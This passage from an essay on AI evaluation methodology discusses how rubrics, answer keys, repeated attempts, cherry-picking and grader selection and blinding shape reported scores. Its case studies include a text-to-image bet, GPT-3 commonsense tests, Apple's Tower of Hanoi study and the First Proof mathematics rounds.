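Other disagreements would have remained whatever the wording. "A bell on its tail" is clear enough, but ten people looking at one picture could not agree whether the object was a bell. A voting rule, such as seven passes out of ten, would have produced a verdict, but people would still have disagreed about what the picture showed. One commenter thought the factory in GPT-4o's cat picture looked more like an old boiler room, and no definition of a factory covers every room a model might draw.

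The published prompts had been online for three years, and several commenters wondered whether GPT-4o had learned from discussions of the bet. One proposed testing it on similar scenes that nobody had written about, such as a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow. Someone replied that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. The bet would have been a stronger test if its terms had included a few secret prompts.

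The bet's wording also could not settle what the result meant, because Alexander and Vitor had agreed on what would win $100 but not on how many objects a model must arrange correctly to count as understanding. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that such models do not understand how the parts of a sentence combine, commented that AI had only "kinda sorta" met his own slightly harder image challenges. Alexander himself found that GPT-4o failed a longer prompt, in which a fox with a raven on its shoulder reads a newspaper while holding a basketball.

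### Criteria that change during grading

The main objection to fixing a rubric in advance is that graders often discover what they care about only by reading the outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They watched nine people who use language models at work try a tool for writing automatic checks. In the standard task, a model picked out the named entities, such as Nike, in 100 tweets, and participants graded the results as good or bad.

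Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant could not decide whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

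Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully set the criteria before judging outputs. Nine people working on one small task are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the image bet fits it. The bet's terms did not specify what a robot farmer should look like because nobody had expected to need a robot farmer.

The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule had no obvious stake in the model's success. If an enthusiast had relaxed it, a sceptic would have suspected motivated grading, and the grades alone could not have shown who was right. This is a reason for researchers to draft the rubric on pilot outputs that do not count towards the result, freeze it, and then score fresh ones. One of Shankar's participants similarly said that everyone should have to look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. The pilot outputs should come from several systems, because a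 rubric drafted on one system's mistakes will be best at catching those mistakes.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses a strict form of this method. Its researchers first tested 14 existing models and refined their protocol. On 25 March 2026 they registered the final version, along with rules for which future models would qualify. They then applied the protocol to six models released afterwards, the first of which provided the confirmatory test. The researchers could not have fitted their criteria to these models' outputs, because the models had not yet come out.

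An evaluation of a single system can follow the same order. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), the developers of a writing system treated every case they had already examined as diagnostic. They fixed the scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal run and kept every failed attempt. They add that researchers who have seen the formal test set cannot tune a later version on it and then present it again as independent evidence.

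A pilot reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. Shankar and colleagues found that participants who had already graded some outputs still refined their criteria as they graded later ones, and some went back to change earlier grades. If a frozen rubric has a gap, researchers can report the score under the registered rubric first and then the score under the revised one, so that readers can see how much the revision changed the result.

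### When the reference answer is wrong

A rubric fixed in advance keeps any mistakes it contains, including mistakes in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Each problem had a definite answer, which the organisers expressed in numbers to minimise judgment in grading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them.

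Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, which lowered its score. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer proved right in every case.

Errors in the answer key usually make a system look less able than it is. A system loses the mark if it solves the problem correctly, and gains one for a wrong answer only if it happens to make the same mistake as the expert. If five answers in a key of 100 are wrong, a perfect system will score about 95, and a sceptic may take the missing five as the limit of what AI can do. As systems improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent failures.

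Chandra and colleagues also changed the grading key after the final runs. Two of their prompts had not fully specified the conventions to use, so the key now allows for the choices the agents made. This was probably fair to the agents, and the paper discloses it. But anyone who adjusts a key to fit the answers has an opportunity to favour the result they want, so disclosure matters even when the adjustment is right. Chandra and colleagues also kept the one problem no agent solved, although they admit that its solution relies on "some play on the terms in the prompt".

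Other physics tests have had much worse answer keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six of these tests. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Across the three tests built from public exercises, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures and blamed the model for only four.

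After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on one test, HLE-Physics, rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent because the test shrank from 202 questions to 116. The model did not gain any correct answers overall, since 47.3 per cent of 202 is about 96 and 78.7 per cent of 116 is about 91. To save effort, the physicists examined only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by the model, and they removed the ones they found to be flawed. Flawed questions should be removed, but the model may also have passed some by guessing what the question writers meant, and the physicists did not look for those.

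The result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The physicists kept 49, repaired 29 of them and used the same grading method before and after the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent. Clarifying the questions may also have made them easier, though Ansari and colleagues maintain that their repairs supplied missing assumptions without simplifying the physics.

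A preregistration can prepare for such errors by specifying how to challenge the key. A second expert could solve each disputed problem without seeing the system's answer, and also check a random sample of the answers that passed, so that failures are not the only results reviewed. The researchers would then publish the score under both the original and corrected keys.

### Registering a biased rubric

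Someone who wants a particular result can register a rubric that favours it. Suppose a model draws each of the bet's five scenes correctly one time in ten. With ten images per prompt, it has a 65 per cent chance of getting any given scene right at least once, and a 77 per cent chance of getting three or more of the five. It would probably win the bet, even though nine in ten of its pictures are wrong. If a sceptic had instead required all five scenes on the first attempt, its chance would have been one in 100,000. Both rules could pass all six steps of preregistration, yet the model would probably look capable under the first and incapable under the second. Alexander reports that GPT-4o's pictures all came on the first try, so it would have met both.

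Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of ability only if one already has a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. They show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. Preregistration makes those assumptions visible and prevents researchers from quietly changing them, but readers still have to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable.

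Readers of a grading study need to know that the success criteria were registered before the grader saw the outputs, and a registration date doesn't always show this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, registered its plan and lists its departures from it, which is good practice, but its only assurance about timing is that the registration came before the manuscript was posted. A registration date also doesn't show whether someone tried the test privately beforehand, or registered several rubrics and published only the one that gave the result they wanted.

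A rubric's author can check for bias by asking whether they would still accept the rubric if the system narrowly passed, and again if it narrowly failed. The debiasing review describes a study in which people judged research less one-sidedly after considering whether they would have rated its quality as highly if it had reached the opposite conclusion. An opponent will usually be better than the author at spotting a rule that is too generous or too harsh. Vitor had accepted the best-of-ten rule before anyone knew the result, and so had little reason to complain in 2025 that it was too lenient.

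## Deciding which attempts count

A rubric defines what counts as a pass on one attempt, but a published score usually summarizes many attempts. Whoever runs the test chooses the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the time and length limits, and whether to report the best attempt or a typical one. They must also decide whether a refusal, a crash or a half-finished answer counts as a failure.

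### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Under the best-of-ten rule in the image bet, a model that succeeds one time in ten would have a 65 per cent chance of passing a scene, because the chance of failing ten independent tries in a row is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. In general, a system that succeeds with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of at least one success in k independent tries, which AI researchers call pass@k. After one success in ten tries, an enthusiast can truthfully say that the system solved the problem, and a sceptic can truthfully say that it failed nine times.

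An average success rate over several problems also doesn't show how the successes are spread among them. Suppose a system gets ten tries at each of 20 problems and passes 20 of the 200 attempts, a rate of 10 per cent. If it has a 10 per cent chance on every problem, it will probably solve about 13 of them at least once. If it always solves two of the problems and never solves the others, it will solve only those two, however many tries it gets.

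A short run of failures proves very little. A system that succeeds 63 per cent of the time will still fail three tries in a row about once in 20, so three straight failures are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as high as 63 per cent. That upper limit falls to 26 per cent after 10 straight failures, 11 per cent after 25, and 3 per cent after 100.

These ceilings apply only to the prompt and settings tested. One such setting, temperature, controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the model picks the word with the highest probability, so a hundred attempts may provide no more evidence than one.

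### GPT-3 and the grape juice

OpenAI's GPT-3 impressed many people in the summer of 2020 with its fluent writing. That August, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review, that it had no idea what it was talking about. They wrote the beginnings of short stories and had GPT-3 continue them. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation included the sentence "You are now dead." In its continuation of another, a lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them.

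The article printed six failures and linked to a full log, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Marcus and Davis graded the log's 157 tests as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had run almost every prompt at two settings, and for at least two of the six printed failures, the other setting had produced a success. One prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway. The article printed GPT-3's answer at temperature zero, which was to saw the door in half. It left out the answer from the other setting, which was to take the table apart, though Marcus and Davis had marked that answer as a success.

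Marcus and Davis had also screened the prompts before the real test. They tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones that got reasonable answers. They kept no record of the dropped prompts, so nobody can work out how often GPT-3 would have failed on the full set. They disclosed all this in the log and called their totals "essentially meaningless".

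The writer Gwern (2020), who later judged the image bet, objected to this kind of test in a page on GPT-3, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Gwern argued that a model can fail because of a clumsy prompt, too few examples or an unsuitable temperature, so a critic has to show that no prompt works, not just that one fails. On one benchmark, GPT-3 had scored below chance in OpenAI's paper, and better prompts raised its score above 70 per cent. Gwern also thought AI Dungeon a poor stand-in for GPT-3, because its developers had tuned the model on adventure stories and the game altered prompts behind the scenes. When Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the prompts that AI Dungeon had failed, it solved about half of them.

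Marcus and Davis had expected the objection. They reported that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly after a longer introduction, which explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine and then offered two options, "dangerous" and "safe". They complained that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They could also have argued that the new wording made the question easier, because it told GPT-3 that the drink might be harmless and offered only two answers, so a random guess would be right half the time.

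The printed failures show that GPT-3 sometimes made mistakes that no sensible adult would make, and so needed supervision. That holds however hard Marcus and Davis had to look. The failures don't show that GPT-3 had no understanding of drinks or furniture, since the same log contains sensible answers about both. Gwern's rule also has a weakness, because a defender can always propose one more prompt. Researchers could have tested the two positions against each other by choosing the best wording on practice questions and then using it on fresh ones, as in the pilot for a rubric.

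Enthusiasts also selected which attempts to show. Gwern estimated that it took about five GPT-3 samples to get one worth showing. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, another enthusiast gave GPT-3 questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. The prompt set them in a scene with the physicist Stephen Hawking, described as very smart and always correct, and GPT-3 handled them all well. The writer added, "I think I had to reroll once", because the model had frozen. Ignoring a freeze is reasonable, but a reader can't check an exclusion that the tester doesn't clearly remember. According to a comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, people like sharing good samples, and critics like sharing bad ones even more.

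### Testing the failures again

In 2022 Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the six prompts from the article, to support his argument in *My Bet* that larger models would overcome such mistakes. The model got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that he was "tipping the scales", because someone who tests only past failures can find improvement but never deterioration. They gave an example of deterioration. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

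The problem is worse when outputs vary at random. Two of the prompts that Alexander found to be fixed, the dining table and a glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette, had each already succeeded once in the 2020 log. An unchanged GPT-3 might well have passed them on another try.

Davis and Marcus ran the newer model on 80 prompts, including those GPT-3 had passed. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50 per cent against 45 per cent in 2020. Chance could easily explain the difference. But they noted that the newer model was much less likely to give absurd answers or wander off the subject, which their three grades could not measure. They also graded strictly. One answer about a diner without a spoon sensibly suggested asking for one, but they failed it because it added that the diner might ask for a fork. Longer answers give a strict grader more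 to object to, so a limit on length can change the score.

*Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022), a companion set of tests, acknowledges that its examples are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentions about ten correct answers that it leaves out. As with the image bet, developers could have read the published prompts. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that a question which had once drawn a string of absurd replies now drew the same sensible one every time. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that change came from general progress or a specific repair.

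### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, a team at Apple published a far more systematic demonstration of incapability, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Two of these puzzles caused most of the argument about the paper.

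In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The player can also put disks on a third peg along the way. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

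Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to nearly zero at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi and at three pairs on River Crossing, even though that puzzle takes only 11 moves. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became very hard, and giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and suggested that such models might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

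The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its strongest point was that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three people, yet Apple's program had scored every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. It added that models had lost marks for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but quoted no answer in which a model recognised this.

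The reply also attributed the failures to limits on length. At about 10 tokens a move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and fits within Apple's limit, but a 13-disk solution takes 82,000 and exceeds it. Apple had tested sizes above 12, and failures on those are not evidence about reasoning. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen had put the limit at six or seven disks because he assumed that models wrote out the full list of moves at every step. After readers objected, he corrected this and argued instead that models were choosing to stop early, citing one that had written, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

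Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he admitted that he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test.

Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, accepted part of the argument about length but pointed out that the moves for eight disks fit easily within the output limit. He was less impressed by the programs, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise with solutions all over the web, so a model can produce the code without understanding the puzzle. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen's later explanation that he had meant the reply as "obvious satire". Marcus emphasized this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calling the reply an "error-ridden joke". The reply did contain errors, but it was still right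 that six pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three.

In Apple's revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They call the larger crossings "less suitable" for testing but do not say they were impossible. They also gave a good answer to the argument that models failed because they ran out of room. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, which is too early for the model to have run out of room. In some other attempts, the model could still have chosen to stop early.

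### What the re-runs found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. Their results partly supported both sides. They used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and Gemini reliably took as many as 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with the boat for two, which the models in Apple's study had struggled with. It struggled most with four and five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

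The results on the Tower of Hanoi were worse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. The researchers concluded that length limits could not fully explain the failures and that the models had real weaknesses. Ten failures in ten tries are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, but even that would be poor on a puzzle with a well-known method.

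Even when the answer is split up, all 255 moves have to be right, so accumulated errors could still explain a failure. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, with no chance to correct itself, finishes eight disks 77 per cent of the time and ten disks 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, it finishes eight disks 8 per cent of the time and ten disks almost never. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same fall in accuracy on a ten-disk version with shuffled labels, and a formula for accumulating random errors fitted it well. The paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

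Apple's team had tried to rule out random word choice by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it still collapsed at eight disks. But the model's most probable move can be wrong even at that setting. A sceptic can also reply that following a simple procedure for 255 steps is part of reasoning, whatever causes the slips. A more informative test would record the kind of mistake. *LEAD* (2026) does this by giving models the best strategy and separating errors in choosing a move from errors in working out where the disks end up.

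Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are old models by the standards of late 2026, so their failures at eight disks are poor evidence about current systems. But GPT-6 Astra's success in physics doesn't show that it would get 255 moves right without tools, and someone would have to run the puzzle to find out.

### Refusals, crashes and unfinished answers

How a tester should count an attempt that produced no complete answer depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what a customer can rely on, a refusal is a failure, because the customer gets nothing to use. If the claim is about whether a system could plan a cyberattack, a refusal shows only that it didn't do so when asked in that way. The outage and the withheld answers in First Proof raised the same issue. A crash in the tester's own software is not evidence about the model and justifies another try, as long as the tester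 also reruns attempts that were going well when they crashed.

A cut-off answer needs a closer look before it is counted as a failure. On the Tower of Hanoi, one attempt may break a rule at move 40, another may make 500 legal moves and hit the output limit, and a third may make ten legal moves and stop to save space. Apple's pass mark counts all three as failures. Reporting the three outcomes separately would have settled much of the argument with Lawsen. Impossible puzzles belong in a test only if "this has no solution" counts as a correct answer.

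Exclusions can also change the number of attempts behind a percentage. Shojaee and colleagues filtered out answers that did not follow the requested format. They report that DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2 per cent of the time, which is impossible with 25 attempts, since each would be worth four percentage points. Four successes in 22 would fit, if the filter had removed three attempts. But they also report 44.1 per cent for the model on a small puzzle with blocks, which requires at least 34 attempts. The cause may be innocent, such as extra runs, but a reader can't determine it from the percentages.

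### Whose skill the best attempt shows

Sceptics have good reason to distrust a best attempt that a person picked. Someone who knows the answers to ten yes-or-no questions can flip a coin for each until it gives the right answer, discard the wrong results, and report a perfect score after about 20 flips. Gwern makes a similar point about writing. A program that chose letters at random would eventually produce a page of Shakespeare, but somebody would have to read enough pages to find it, and that reader would supply all the literary judgment.

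Rewording a prompt after each wrong answer adds even more human skill. The person notices the mistake, guesses its cause and steers the system away from it. By the time the system succeeds, the person may have solved most of the problem. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't do this, so they won't get the performance shown in the demonstration.

The objection is much weaker when a machine does the selecting. If Lean can pick out the correct proof, a system that succeeds one time in ten can solve theorems dependably with about ten tries each. Essays and research plans have no such checker, so a best-of-ten result is the work of both the system and the person who selected it. Reporting the amount of selection as a number, as Gwern does, is more honest than showing only the highlights, as is usual. A poem worth showing took 50 to 100 samples from GPT-2 and about five from GPT-3.

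### A log of every attempt

The remedy is to record every attempt, exclusion and human intervention, starting with the first prompt anyone tries. For each attempt, the log should give the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, the limits, the full output and the reason the attempt ended. It should also include practice runs, labelled separately. Marcus and Davis's log came close to this standard, since it included even the tests they had rerun because of typing errors. It lacked the prompts that AI Dungeon had answered well, the ones most favourable to GPT-3.

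The published result should give the score per attempt and per problem, and list anything left out. For the imaginary system with 20 problems, it might read: "The system passed 20 of 200 attempts and solved 13 of 20 problems at least once in ten tries. We reran all six attempts that crashed and counted the four refusals as failures. We gave no hints and made no changes to the prompt after the first attempt."

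## Choosing the graders and hiding the source of the work

Even with a complete log of attempts, someone has to judge the outputs. A test's organiser chooses the graders and decides how much to tell them about where the work came from, and both choices can change the score. First Proof, which ran three rounds in 2026, is a good case study because entrants graded themselves in the first round and independent referees graded anonymised work in the other two.

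### Who picks the graders

Developers often pick the graders themselves. This is quick, and it lets outside experts see the work of a system that the company has not released. But a developer usually knows roughly which experts admire its systems, and it can keep asking experts until enough approve. A reader who sees three favourable opinions can't tell whether the developer asked three people or ten. Sceptics can likewise look for the strictest expert in the field.

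A neutral body has less reason to prefer one result, though it depends on specialists to suggest graders who can follow the work. Its members may also expect a particular outcome. Tamara Kolda, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof's first round, wrote a guest blog post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, which opens with the line that mathematicians are "finally calling the industry's bluff". Anyone who runs a test to call a bluff has as much reason as a developer to blind the graders.

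Whoever picks the graders should at least disclose how they chose them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI recalls that one of its models scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but does not mention who marked the answers. The score would be stronger evidence if it came from the olympiad's official markers than if it came from a panel OpenAI had picked.

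### A first round without official graders

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems they had solved but not published, and gave everyone about a week to try them. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that they had no funding and no formal grading process, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the answers. The entrants therefore gave the first verdicts.

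OpenAI posted its proofs on 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that six of the ten had "a high chance of being correct", but mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one. Six days later OpenAI withdrew its claim to have solved Problem 2 and settled on at least five, based on "feedback from experts" it did not name. Experts' comments also shaped some of the proofs themselves, because OpenAI had asked the model to expand them after experts commented. For some problems, OpenAI had used human judgment to choose the best of several attempts.

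Google DeepMind's entry was a mathematics agent called Aletheia. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers ran two versions of it and chose the better answer to each problem. Aletheia answered six problems and gave no answer to the rest. The team asked at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, to assess each answer. The experts unanimously accepted five of the six answers but disagreed about Problem 8, in symplectic geometry.

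Three outside specialists had judged that answer correct before the deadline. A mathematician inside the company then expressed doubts, so the team asked more people. Five of the seven experts accepted the proof and two considered it incomplete. A team that cared only about its score could have stopped after the first three approvals. But Feng and colleagues sought extra opinions only when the experts felt less confident, so a flawed proof that convinced all its first readers would not have received further review.

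The seven experts essentially agreed about the mathematics. None found an error, and most thought parts of two steps were vague or sketchy. They disagreed about whether such a proof was "publishable after minor revisions", which was the team's definition of correct. A panel chosen by a neutral body could have split the same way, because the definition did not specify how much detail a proof may leave out.

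Estimates of the overall result also varied. Harvard's mathematics department wrote that AI had solved at least six of the ten problems. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, put the number at up to eight, "at least partially". OpenAI's list of five problems and Google DeepMind's list of six have three in common, so together they cover eight. That total counts the disputed Problem 8 as solved and accepts both companies' verdicts as correct.

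Outsiders using public models had solved only three problems. Howlett lists several possible reasons for the gap, including better unreleased models and undisclosed help from mathematicians. Nobody outside the companies could tell which of these applied, so the organisers decided to run every system themselves in the second round.

### What to hide

The name of the system is the easiest thing to hide. A grader who doesn't know whether a proof came from OpenAI or from a university team can't favour either one, at least not deliberately. The organiser has to remove names, file details and any standard wording that a system adds to its answers.

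To hide whether a human or a machine wrote the work, the organiser must include some human proofs. Otherwise, the graders will know that every proof came from an AI system as soon as they learn what the test is for. Shuffling the names would then prevent favouritism between systems, but not bias for or against AI systems in general. The human proofs must also look like the AI ones, because a typed 12-page AI answer is easy to tell from a five-page human answer with hand-drawn figures.

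Graders can also pick up which result the organiser wants. A developer who asks an expert to "confirm" a proof reveals the preferred answer, as does a critic who asks someone to find the mistake. A neutral request would use the same words for every output and conceal who is paying for the review. The organiser should also keep each grader's verdict from the others until all have submitted, or a confident colleague may sway the rest.

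Blinding is worth this trouble because, as the clinical trials showed, assessors who know which patients received the new treatment tend to overstate its benefits. But blinding only removes bias that depends on the hidden information, so it can't correct a bad rubric or make an unqualified grader competent.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues borrowed most of their procedure from mathematics journals. The problems' contributors suggested experts who could judge the answers, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, 30 in all. The contributors had promised not to work for or advise AI companies between March and September 2026.

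Four systems attempted ten problems each and produced 39 solutions, because ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 6 was lost to a server outage. The organisers gave each solution a random animal name, and only the editors knew which system had written it. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them read each solution, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into a single grade.

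A grade of "essentially flawless" meant that only matters of style were open to dispute. "Minor revisions" meant a few easily corrected errors, "major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to fix, and "reject" meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. The first two grades counted as passes and the other two as failures, and only this distinction affected the score.

Some referees asked where the boundary between minor and major revisions lay. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field had repaired it. If the referee would trust the repair without checking it, the solution needed minor revisions, and otherwise it needed major ones. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras, took the right approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a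 week to fix it. The answer received "major revisions" and failed.

This rule is clearer than "publishable after minor revisions", because journals differ in what they will publish. But it still requires a referee to judge whether an imagined colleague could repair a gap. Two referees may disagree about whether the same repair is routine, particularly if only one has made a similar repair before.

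The other rule set a minimum grade of "minor revisions" for any comprehensible and correct solution, which allowed the uncredited Möbius proofs to pass. The answer to Problem 7 by the team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) passed for the same reason. The referees agreed that this answer would not meet publication standards, and it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. They worked out what the word probably meant and found the arguments correct.

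The minimum passing grade had a large effect on the results. The editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions, and 12 of those 17 needed minor revisions. The referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 11 of the 17. If every solution with a citation problem had failed, ProofCouncil's score would have fallen from six to at most two, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's from five to one. Hiding the names of the systems does not settle whether citations should count.

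### Judgments that blinding left in place

The organisers chose the problems partly by testing them on AI. In April, the contributors tried their candidate problems on several public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems used in the test. The organisers discarded one other problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. They discarded another at its author's request because a model found a reference that led quickly to the answer.

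Screening made sense for a test meant to go beyond looking things up. But because the organisers had removed some of the easiest cases, a score of six out of ten does not imply that AI can solve 60 per cent of the small problems that come up in research. The true proportion could be higher. The organisers discarded only two problems at this stage, so the screening may not have changed the score much. Their request for problems that needed a "nonstandard insight" could easily have mattered more.

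The editors knew which system had written each solution when they settled the final grades. Abouzaid and colleagues call the process double blind, but they mean only that the referees did not know the systems and that the referees' names were not public. Publishing the individual recommendations reduces the risk of bias, because readers can see where the editors had to choose between conflicting ones. The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, printed a chart of every referee's grade that shows whether each request for minor revisions concerned the mathematics or the citations.

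ProofCouncil's missing answer to Problem 6 shows how knowing the source can affect a score. Its developers could choose between six out of ten and six out of nine, but the editors wrote that it would plausibly have earned "essentially flawless" on the problem, which would make the score seven out of ten. They reasoned that ProofCouncil was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which had earned that grade on Problem 6, and that it had done at least as well as ChatGPT on all the other problems. This is a sensible guess, but it depends entirely on knowing which systems were which, and there was no proof for a referee to grade.

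### A competitor's panel

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology later had ten invited mathematicians regrade both rounds, with at least three for each problem, and hid which system had produced each solution. Their paper, *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), introduced a research agent of that name and compared it with earlier entrants.

For the first round, the panel called a proof correct or incorrect only if everyone agreed, and inconclusive otherwise. It found five of Aletheia's six answers correct and one inconclusive, which matches Google DeepMind's own report. In a set of proofs labelled "GPT-5.2R", apparently OpenAI's submission, it found three correct, three incorrect and four inconclusive. OpenAI's claim of five correct proofs could be right if two of the four inconclusive ones are sound.

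Requiring unanimity makes the result depend on the size of the panel. Suppose each expert has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sound but sketchy proof, independently of the others. Three experts will all accept it 73 per cent of the time, but seven will do so only 48 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind required only a majority, so it counted its five-to-two verdict as a success, though the Georgia Tech panel would have called the same votes inconclusive.

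The panel's results for the second round differ more from the official ones:

| System | Editors' passes | "Essentially flawless" only | Georgia Tech panel's passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| UCLA | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Princeton's Momus | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both groups passed a solution if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions, but they must have disagreed about at least five of the 39 solutions, one from ProofCouncil and two each from UCLA and ChatGPT. The totals do not show which ones. The new panel passed fewer solutions from UCLA and ChatGPT and more from ProofCouncil, so it was not simply harsher on its hosts' competitors.

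RMA came first in both comparisons, with eight out of ten each time, and its developers had invited the graders. Blinding makes deliberate favouritism less likely, but the rival proofs were already online under their systems' names, and mathematicians had publicly discussed many of them. A grader who recognised those proofs could have worked out that an unfamiliar one was probably RMA's. Regrading is most convincing when someone with no system in the comparison picks the graders.

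### "C–" and "Humans outperform AI"

The organisers published the second-round results on 10 June 2026. Scientific American presented them as a school grade in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and Nature as a contest in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Gulf News went further a week later in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026).

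On a common American scale, 70 per cent earns a C– and 60 per cent a D–. The headline grade therefore fits the four systems' combined total of seven solved problems better than the best system's six. Scientific American gave the best system "six or seven" and ChatGPT "four to five", explaining that some answers fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold". The best system solved six and ChatGPT five, according to the editors' published decisions.

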